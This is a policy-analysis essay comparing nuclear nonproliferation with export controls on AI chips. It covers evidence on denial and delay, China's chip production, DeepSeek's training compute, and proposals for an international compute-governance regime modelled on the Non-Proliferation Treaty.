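Another way to measure the effect of denial is to study countries that received help. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) asked whether countries that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" from another state were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The term covered help with designing or building weapons, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but not ordinary reactors.

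The data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, or 5,901 country-years. Twelve countries received this kind of help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had weapons by 2000. Six others built weapons without it. Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the risk that a country without weapons will acquire them in a given year. The coefficient for assistance was 2.093, which means that help from abroad made the risk about 8.1 times as high (e^2.093).

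Countries may receive help because they are already trying to build a bomb, so Kroenig ran the model again on only the 18 countries with weapons programmes. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

| Factor | Effect on risk, all countries | Effect on risk, countries with a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 8.1 times | 4.4 times |
| Industrial capacity above a threshold | 31 times | 26 times |
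| One point more democratic on a 20-point scale | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

The estimates are imprecise because so few countries have become nuclear states. For the countries with programmes, the standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.1 to 17 times the risk. Kroenig's result held when he dropped China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, and the effect was larger when he matched recipients with similar countries that got no help. Matching can account for wealth, rivalries and alliances, but not for how badly a government wanted the bomb.

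Past cases suggest how foreign help might matter. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, supplied a weapon design and trained its scientists, and Israel had a weapon by 1967. When China sent Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked. Kroenig contrasts these cases with Egypt, which the Soviet Union and China refused to help. But Egypt is an awkward example, because the same article lists it as a recipient of French reprocessing help in 1980.

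Kroenig's and Kemp's results are more compatible than they first appear. Industrial capacity had a much larger effect than assistance, and Kroenig set a modest threshold for it. A country had to make its own steel and have more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. As more countries pass that level, fewer need what suppliers withhold. Kroenig also measured help with whole plants, bomb designs and material, so the finding supports restraint in selling those more than it supports controls on a list of dual-use items such as pumps and inverters.

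### Programmes that never started

Kemp and Kroenig mostly compare countries by what they managed to build. If refusals work mainly by discouraging governments from starting a programme, this comparison misses most of the cases where they worked, because there is no programme to study.

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible, they have deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes, especially governments that depend on the United States for trade and security, but have not been effective at halting programmes already under way. Miller's evidence includes statistics on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

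Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can understate how well sanctions work. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb, and sixteen drop the idea because sanctions would ruin them. The other four trade little with the United States and go ahead. The United States sanctions all four, and one stops. The imposed sanctions worked in one case out of four, but the threat and the sanctions together stopped seventeen of the twenty governments.

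Export controls probably have a similar hidden effect, because a government that expects suppliers to refuse may not try. The "determined buyer" is therefore partly a product of the policy. Controls and sanctions deter the governments that can be deterred, so those still trying are the hardest to stop, which makes the controls look weaker than they are.

It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to export controls. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly accept that sanctions worked. But Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to restrict the market in the same years, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of American sanctions. Andrew Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also worked against the spread of nuclear weapons. Gheorghe's counts show that sales of the most sensitive nuclear plants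 fell after 1975, but that fall is also difficult to attribute to any one of these causes.

American leverage may also be weakening. Anderson and Bell (2023) credit US policy with helping to keep proliferation slow since 1945, but argue that a less favourable balance of power, polarised politics at home and reduced legitimacy abroad are making that policy less effective.

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch offers a reason why delay can become prevention. In *Nuclear Decisions*, Koch argues that leaders decide repeatedly whether to speed up a weapons programme or turn back, depending on what their generals and scientists tell them and on how hard international conditions make the work. Koch divides those conditions into three periods, 1941–64, 1965–74 and 1975 onwards, each more restrictive than the last. A programme that takes fifteen years instead of eight therefore gives a government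 many more occasions to abandon it.

The evidence for this is uneven. Koch studied nine countries, and decisions made in secret leave few records. For instance, in the account of a Soviet decision in 1942, the claims about which options an official hid from Stalin rely on two secondary works. The general idea doesn't depend on that case, and South Korea's retreat in 1976 fits it well.

### How far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's

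China is a competent, rich and determined buyer that depends on the United States less than South Korea did in 1976. The nuclear evidence suggests that denial would delay China and raise its costs rather than stop it.

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, doesn't publish its output. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated in testimony to Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

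The 910C joins two processors in one package and performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 12,800, or four-fifths of the H100's. If Huawei met its reported production plan for 2026, that year's chips would have the processing power of about 485,000 H100s. That is less than a third of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

Some of that output also depends on foreign parts. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's 910C in 2025, it found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had apparently stockpiled these parts before controls tightened or obtained them through intermediaries. The chips are therefore evidence of stockpiling and diversion as much as of domestic production, and the stockpiled parts will eventually run out.

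Two shortages limit how fast China can replace it. The first concerns lithography. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.28. The best deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nanometres. An extreme ultraviolet machine, with light of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, reaches about 11 nanometres.

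Chinese factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print fine layers by exposing the same layer several times with the pattern slightly shifted. That works, but every extra step can spoil the chip. If a process needs 30 extra steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, only about 74 percent (0.99^30) of the chips that would otherwise have worked survive. The factories therefore produce fewer working chips, and each one costs more.

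Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The machine produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

High-bandwidth memory is also scarce in China because Chinese producers make almost none of it. A chipmaker that solved its lithography problem would still need this memory to put beside its processors.

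Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market is weaker evidence of Chinese success than it sounds. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had dropped from 95 percent to zero. But market share measures only how sales are divided. If Nvidia once sold 950,000 of a million chips and now sells none of 300,000, Chinese makers' share has risen from 5 percent to 100 percent, but the country's buyers get less than a third as many chips. The figure also leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

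### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to its being trained with less computation than its leading competitors.

Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research on the next generation of models. Chinese teams, Lin said, were stretched thin and used most of their computing power to serve customers. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

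Companies rarely advertise their weaknesses to customers and investors, so these admissions deserve some weight. They could also be a plea for looser controls or for more money from Beijing. They don't suggest that the controls had stopped Chinese AI. In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the strongest public American ones by some months.

### DeepSeek as a test case

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to argue that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. According to the paper, the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power but didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data (training text generated by other models) rather than access to the most advanced chips.

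DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This widely reported figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. At the H100's release price, 2,048 chips would cost about $70 million.

The H800 was a slightly weakened version of Nvidia's H100, and BIS didn't restrict it until October 2023. DeepSeek therefore shows what a skilled team could do with two thousand nearly unrestricted chips, which tells us more about a loophole in the controls than about the effect of denial. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had then tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and returned to Nvidia's for training.

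Still, critics of the controls are right that DeepSeek got far more out of its chips than many people had expected. V3 has 671 billion weights, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per weight used for each token, and DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 1/150 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would have needed 18 times as much computation as V3. V3 also compresses the data it stores about a conversation, which eases the memory limits described earlier.

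### Better algorithms as a substitute for chips

Efficiency gains like these substitute for chips, since a developer that needs a tenth of the computation can manage with a tenth of the chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

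If the computation needed for a fixed task halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months (log₂(10) × 8). If controls left a developer with a tenth of the chips that some dangerous use requires, better algorithms alone would close the gap in a little over two years. Controls on a particular capability can therefore delay a developer by only a few years unless officials keep tightening them.

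Keeping a rival behind is different, because the rival's better algorithms narrow the gap only if the leader doesn't have them too. DeepSeek published its model and many of its methods, and American developers were free to copy them.

A rough formula turns a shortage of chips into a lag:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved every eight months, which is the same as efficiency improving by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these trends make effective compute grow by a factor of about 12 a year.

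| The leader's advantage in computing power | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 5 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 20 times | 15 months |

The formula assumes that the gap stays constant, that both sides know the same methods, and that only training compute matters. It still explains why a large shortage of chips can lead to a fairly small lag in models. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute has a severe shortage, but its models would be less than a year behind. If progress slowed until effective compute only doubled each year, the same tenfold gap would mean a lag of more than three years.

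A chip shortage can have effects beyond the lag in the best model. A developer may train one good model but lack the chips to serve it to many customers or run many experiments, as Lin described.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Chatham House treats DeepSeek's methods and Huawei's Mate60 Pro, a 2023 phone that surprised American officials, as rational responses to the controls. Before 2022 most Chinese developers bought Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with familiar software. Chinese chip designers had trouble finding customers, so they had little revenue to spend on improvements. The controls, and later Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases, gave these companies a market they could hardly have won by competing.

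But China had wanted its own chip industry for years. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its 2015 industrial plan. In July 2022, three months before BIS issued its rule, TechInsights found an advanced chip made by the contract chipmaker SMIC. Chatham House's phone example has the same problem, since SMIC had begun work on the technology behind the phone's processor well before the rule.

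The state funds show how hard it is to separate the two explanations.

| Year | Size of the national chip fund |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The fund grew by 47 percent from the first round to the second and by 69 percent from the second to the third. The faster growth after 2022 could mean that the controls spurred China to spend more, but the fund was already growing before then, so China might have gone ahead anyway. The 2019 round isn't a clean baseline either, because Washington had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in May 2019.

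Denial probably works differently for chips than for the machines that make them. Refusing to sell finished chips gave Chinese designers customers and made Beijing more willing to spend, and it did nothing by itself to stop them from producing more. Refusing to sell lithography machines gave Chinese toolmakers customers, but it also took away equipment that chip factories needed. A policy that restricts chips and leaves machines on sale would therefore backfire the most. Washington's policy came close to that between October 2022 and the middle of 2023, while Dutch and Japanese machines were still available.

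A country that imports an enrichment plant accepts inspectors, depends on the supplier for spare parts and leaves a trail of orders. If suppliers refuse to sell and it has to build its own machines, the work takes longer, but outsiders lose those sources of information and influence.

### What one or two years are worth

New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* defends delay by comparing it to medicine, where nobody faults doctors for prolonging life without abolishing death. The comparison is fair up to a point, but how useful a delay is depends on what can happen in the meantime.

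A delay can prevent a bomb if something such as a change of government, a war or a bargain ends the nuclear programme in the meantime. If the chance of such an event is 5 percent a year, a two-year delay has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.95²) of preventing the bomb, and a ten-year delay has about a 40 percent chance. If the annual chance is 20 percent, a two-year delay has a 36 percent chance of preventing it.

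Timing can matter a great deal, as it did in Iraq, which had only recently tested a centrifuge when the inspections after the Gulf War ended its programme. If it had reached that stage two years earlier, it might have had material for a bomb when the war came. Romania had extracted plutonium in 1985 but had no weapon when Ceaușescu fell four years later. In Pakistan, by contrast, the government changed several times while suppliers were withholding parts, and each new government continued the programme.

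Jenkins counts nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and writes that seven stopped well short of a weapon by choice or under persuasion. The count seems to leave out North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb. It still suggests that most governments have a far from negligible chance of stopping in any given year. Jenkins also warns against giving up too much to gain delay, and asks whether the United States and Europe should abandon a deal with Iran merely because Iran refused to dismantle any of its 19,000 centrifuges.

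Hardly anyone expects a delay in getting AI chips to make China give up AI. The delay is supposed to help because the United States keeps advancing in the meantime. The largest training runs grow 4.2 times a year, or almost eighteenfold in two years, so a developer two years behind would reach today's level when the leaders were already far ahead. A simple fission bomb, by contrast, would be just as destructive if it arrived two years late.

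The value of such a lead depends on how its holder uses it. A year would be valuable if the leading models could find flaws in important software and engineers repaired them before a rival had models able to exploit them. It would be worth much less if companies and armed forces took three years to put a new model to use, because the follower could build comparable models before the leader had gained much from its own. Chatham House similarly argues that spreading AI through the economy now matters as well as building the best model first.

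The drawback of the delay may also come later than the benefit. If China has working extreme ultraviolet machines by 2030, refusing to sell it such machines will no longer have much effect. Suppliers would then have used up their main source of leverage to gain the years before that, and whether this was worthwhile would depend on whether those years were unusually important for AI.

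## The argument for treating chips like nuclear material

Several authors want to turn the American chip controls into an international regime modelled on the nuclear one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that many of those lessons hold even if the two technologies are not much alike. For example, the failure of a nuclear plan can help explain why a similar plan for AI would fail. Copying a suppliers' regime, however, requires chips to resemble nuclear material in the respects that make the nuclear regime work.

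### Three proposals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still in the data centre, and officials would confirm that old chips had been scrapped rather than secretly resold. Chips would also check their own location and stop working without regular authorisation.

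Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to deal with rival powers. They expect each great power to threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let another power dominate it. Yet their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that illegally reroutes its chips to China, so the same licences would also restrict a rival state.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would set standards for training the largest models safely and securely and monitor whether countries enforced them. Only countries that complied could import large numbers of the best chips.

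| What members would give | What members would get |
|---|---|
| Domestic rules for the largest training runs, which the agency checks | Permission to buy the best chips in large numbers |
| A record of where their chips are, open to audit | Assurance that other members follow the same rules |
| A refusal to export such chips to countries that do not comply | Help with skills and computing infrastructure |

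Belfield would build on the existing controls, which mainly target China, but the agreement would apply to any country without adequate rules. One purpose is to prevent "compute havens", countries whose lax regulation would attract developers as tax havens attract money. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China.

The third plan would apply to every developer in the world. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop all training runs above a chosen size. An international body would keep a registry of chips and inspect the factories that make them. Governments would license exports and cap the number of chips produced each year, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled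 drugs. Chips would have built-in limits on how much computation they could do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a treaty for such a moratorium, taking some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues set out what a pause would require, without assuming that the political will or the technology for one exists yet.

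### The argument in six premises

None of the three works sets out its reasoning in quite this form, but together they suggest the following argument:

1. Nobody can build or use dangerous AI without advanced chips.
2. Only a few suppliers can provide those chips.
3. Governments can count the chips and find out where they are.
4. Inspectors can tell harmful uses from ordinary ones.
5. The main suppliers share an interest in restraint.
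6. The countries left out will accept the terms.

If all six premises are true, suppliers could keep dangerous AI from barred buyers much as they try to keep nuclear weapons from them. The first three premises concern whether control is possible. If the fourth is false, the control regime would have to restrict a great deal of harmless work. The last two concern whether governments would set up such a regime and tolerate it.

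### Premise 1: dangerous AI needs advanced chips

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a nuclear explosion and a large language model both require finite physical inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues add that models trained with more computation are reliably more capable, citing a correlation of over 95 percent between training computation and performance on standard tests.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reply in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, but better algorithms can partly replace it, whereas they can't reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months or so, a limit on chips that is strict today will be loose in a few years.

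People can also copy a trained model, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. DeepSeek has published its V3 model, whose 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight of Nvidia's H20 chips have a total of 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. A group that downloads V3 can therefore run it on a single eight-chip server, although DeepSeek needed about two thousand chips to train it.

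Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, because chip controls are only one of their three defences against rogue actors. The other two are for companies to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and to build in safeguards against misuse. New capabilities also usually appear first in models trained with the most computation, so chip controls could work while only the largest developers have those capabilities.

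The premise is therefore well supported for a rival state that wants to train the largest models, but much weaker for a terrorist group that only wants to run a published one. The comparison with uranium is mainly about terrorist groups.

### Premise 2: few can supply them

Belfield notes that each item on the NSG's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement would need only a few governments to start.

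Belfield concludes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. But the figures count makers of industrial goods such as inverters and pressure sensors, so they do not directly measure how concentrated the supply of enriched uranium is. They do show that a buyer refused an inverter has more alternative suppliers than a buyer refused an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

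Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is temporary because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. Huawei already makes AI chips, though its production is small and partly depends on stockpiled foreign parts. Ansari warns that any controls governments build into chips could take about as long to develop and spread as the concentration will last.

Against this, Belfield notes that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Companies attracted by the high profits have tried to break into its near-monopolies and mostly failed. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a developer that wants to stay among the leaders has to keep buying them, and suppliers would keep some influence over buyers that already had chips.

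The premise therefore holds for now. It would no longer hold if Huawei could make enough chips to export them in quantity, because American allies could then not run a suppliers' regime alone.

### Premise 3: chips can be counted and located

A chip is a physical object with a serial number, so it is easier to track than algorithms or data, which have no fixed location. Belfield suggests that a registry of AI chips could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). The registry could leave out the processors in phones and cars, because the best AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

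Even so, AI chips are mass-market goods, unlike fissile material. Highly enriched uranium is not sold to the public, and a country that has any usually keeps it at a few guarded sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that factories make millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civil uses. Universities, banks and start-ups buy them, and resellers trade them second-hand. A regime for chips would have to deal with thousands of ordinary businesses that have no experience of inspection and do not want to be inspected.

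Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. That is plausible for the largest sites, since 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts before cooling and need a large building and a matching power supply. But a thousand draw only 0.7 megawatts, which would hardly stand out in an industrial district. Ansari reports that infrared images can reveal hidden data centres by their heat, but nobody has published error rates for recognising AI training from power use.

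The best reply is that a chip regime can work without finding every chip. Belfield would exclude small-scale computing and audit the registry at random, since a leading AI project needs so many chips that a large diversion should show up in a sample. Ansari similarly proposes that chips don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal.

This reply works for a rival assembling a huge cluster, but less well for rogue actors, who may need only one server. To find a single server, chip inspectors would need accuracy close to that of nuclear accounting.

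### Premise 4: harmful use can be told from ordinary use

Uranium enrichment gives nuclear inspectors a physical measure, because most power reactors need far lower enrichment than bombs do. A dust sample can show that a plant has exceeded the level it declared. Inspectors have to check the plants and the fuel, but not how people use the electricity.

Supporters of chip controls use the size of a training run as their measure. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, because governments often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained it. Under this approach, a large run is legal but leads to a notification, a risk assessment and tests of the finished model.

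The size of a training run is a crude measure of risk, however. Two runs of 10²⁶ operations look alike even if one produces a model for designing medicines and the other a model for designing pathogens, and a single model may be able to do both. Horowitz and Kahn argue more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology and not itself a weapon. Much harm could also come from the use of finished models, which may happen in small amounts on many machines. To find harmful uses, inspectors would have to look at what customers were doing.

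Power meters don't solve the problem either. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling.

A pause would largely avoid the difficulty, because it would stop every training run above the limit, whatever its purpose. But the limit then has to be low enough to catch all the dangerous runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a ceiling in existing proposals. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100s could reach that in about two months:

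10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5 million seconds, or 58 days

Inspectors would therefore have to watch every site with about a thousand such chips. The limit is a fiftieth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, but three times what DeepSeek used for V3, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 legally. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit as algorithms improve. Each reduction would make it apply to more universities and small companies.

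Belfield answers more modestly that the threshold only has to select the few runs that deserve a closer look. That is reasonable for deciding which models to test, but it doesn't give a supplier evidence that a buyer is breaking its promise, as the enrichment level does for a nuclear inspector.

### Premise 5: the main suppliers want restraint

Bitter rivals have cooperated on nuclear exports before. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a document in which Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union saw a common danger and formed a tacit partnership. Serious negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in Geneva in 1965.

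After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country would benefit if terrorists obtained them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for similar cooperation with China. They argue that if the United States guarded its own chips as carefully as fissile material, it might persuade China to do the same.

China, however, can block any new rule in the NSG, whereas it is the main target of the chip controls. If a chip group copied the NSG's consensus procedure and included China, China would be unlikely to agree to a rule against itself. A group without China could adopt such a rule, but it would have to rely on allies that already disagree with Washington about the danger.

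In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they reach a similar understanding.

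A government can refuse to sell to a rival and still cooperate with it against others, as the United States did for decades with the Soviet Union. Through CoCom, it restricted sales of nuclear goods and other technology to the Soviet bloc, and in the NSG it worked with Moscow to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had its own bombs and nuclear industry, so it could take part as an equal despite the refusals. China, by contrast, is still short of advanced chips, and American policy aims to prolong that shortage.

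The premise is therefore implausible for a regime aimed at China, though it is plausible for one aimed at terrorists. China will have more reason to join a suppliers' group once it exports good chips of its own, but by then the attempt to deny it chips will largely have failed.

### Premise 6: those left out will accept the terms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that 191 states have nevertheless joined it. Countries will therefore accept unequal terms if they get enough in return.

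*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept inspection. Members also gain some assurance that their neighbours aren't building bombs.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help should pay particular attention to the needs of developing areas. Much of the help is for purposes other than generating electricity. Maletta and colleagues list the use of radiation to breed better crops, control insects and treat patients, and the use of nuclear techniques to find water and trace pollution. The IAEA runs a technical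 cooperation programme for such work, and the United States has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries.

Governments have never agreed on how much Article IV promises. The United States has argued that the article gives no unconditional right to a particular technology and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer serves the treaty's aims. France has said the right covers only non-sensitive items, though it also suggested reviewing whether the rules for those items were too strict. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, stresses the words "fullest possible" and wants access without discrimination.

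### The cartel charge and China's resolutions

Many developing countries call the NSG a cartel because a small group of sellers wrote the rules and most buyers had no vote. The Non-Aligned Movement wants all states to negotiate any such rules together. Pakistan also accuses the group of double standards because it made an exception for India. These critics use "cartel" as an insult, but Gheorghe uses it to explain how nuclear controls work, as do Horowitz and Kahn.

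China took up the complaint at the UN General Assembly. Its three resolutions say that controls against weapons of mass destruction shouldn't limit the right to use technology for peaceful purposes, and criticise "undue" restrictions on trade.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Support rose by 27 votes while opposition stayed at 53. Abstentions fell by only eight, so most of the increase came from more countries voting. China had campaigned for these votes. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, 53 African countries agreed to support the next resolution.

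The NSG's own members were divided. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted with China all three times. Brazil abstained in 2022 and voted in favour in 2024, while Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against. The United Arab Emirates, which has declared that it follows the NSG's guidelines, supported all three resolutions.

Maletta and colleagues report that several states and commentators see the resolutions mainly as an attack on American restrictions on chips and other technology. The changes in the text fit this view. In 2022 China wanted the suppliers' groups open to all states and called for a universal system of rules. The 2024 version condemned "unilateral coercive measures" but asked only that the groups be inclusive within their existing mandates. China therefore seems more interested in discrediting American controls than in replacing the NSG, which it belongs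 to. It also restricts its own exports of rare earths, which weakens its case as a defender of free access.

The votes are still relevant to the sixth premise because more than half of the UN's 193 members supported the 2024 text, and many had grievances of their own. For example, Saudi Arabia objected to agreements outside the treaty that keep developing countries from technology they need.

### How the suppliers answer

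Nuclear suppliers say they rarely refuse a sale to a treaty member, and that a seller who trusts the controls can sell more freely. Maletta and colleagues cite studies that found more high-technology trade in countries with export controls, but this is only a correlation, and countries may adopt controls because their trade is growing. The suppliers also point out that the NSG publishes its lists for anyone to use and restricts no country by name. If a government refuses a licence, the buyer's complaint is with that government. They respond to China's resolutions by saying that the real problem is China's policy of combining civil and military research.

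These answers are fairly good for the NSG, especially since the failure of civil nuclear programmes seems to have more to do with money and domestic politics. They would be harder to give for chips. American rules name countries, and Washington wrote them without asking the buyers. The United States also can't say that it has refused only states with suspicious programmes, because its rules restrict Chinese companies that want chips for ordinary business. Since November 2026 sellers have also needed licences for Malaysia and Brazil, because Washington fears that the chips will go elsewhere, though it doesn't accuse either country of seeking a dangerous capability.

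### What a comparable offer would be

Several proposals include something like Article IV. In Belfield's plan, the international agency would both check safeguards and promote access to AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Participating states would regulate their most capable AI, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering safe AI technology to countries that agree to stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also treats shared resources as an incentive to join, and cites Dennis and others, who suggest that the leading states might welcome sharing because it could increase their market share.

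The offer could take at least three forms.

| Offer | What the country gains | What the supplier can do if the country breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its own data centre, local skills and control of its data | Refuse new chips, while the old ones keep working |
| Time on chips in a shared data centre | The ability to train its own models | Cut off access |
| Use of finished models | Services without the cost of training | Cut off access |

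Countries that want independence will prefer the chips themselves, because those are the hardest for a supplier to take back. A nuclear supplier has more influence than a chip supplier, because an imported reactor needs fresh fuel. Shared pools of computing power are a possible compromise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that countries which seriously or repeatedly break the rules could lose access to them. But a country that depends on such a pool would have to trust the operator with its data and its future access.

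A serious offer would be expensive. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI. That would buy roughly 15,000 H100s at their release price, or 150 for each of 100 countries, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had access to more than 100 times the full 15,000.

Washington has already tried one such offer. The diffusion rule promised a larger chip quota to countries that signed a security agreement. Several governments resented being placed in the second tier, and after Washington abandoned the rule, the United Arab Emirates negotiated its own deal. This is limited evidence, since Nvidia also opposed the rule and countries had little time to sign, but it suggests that governments want chips enough to bargain for them and would rather negotiate alone than accept a lower rank.

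Belfield accepts that the Secure Chips Agreement would create a similar hierarchy and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates might object, but argues that existing controls are harsher. They offer China no way to regain access to the best chips, whereas the agreement would let any country regain it by accepting inspections. This argument is strong for a buyer such as Malaysia, which might gladly exchange case-by-case licensing for a dependable right to import. But China would have to admit inspectors from an agency run by its rivals, so it would probably prefer to build its own chips. It could also sell them to other countries, which could then play the two sides against each other as India did with reactors in the 1950s.

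The terms would also require buyers to give up more than the nuclear terms do. A country that wants electricity loses little by giving up 90 percent enriched uranium, because its reactors don't use it. A country that gives up large training runs may lose a valuable industry along with a dangerous capability, since both need the same chips. And it would gain less security in return. Argentina is clearly safer if Brazil has no bomb, but much less obviously safer if Brazil has no large data centre.

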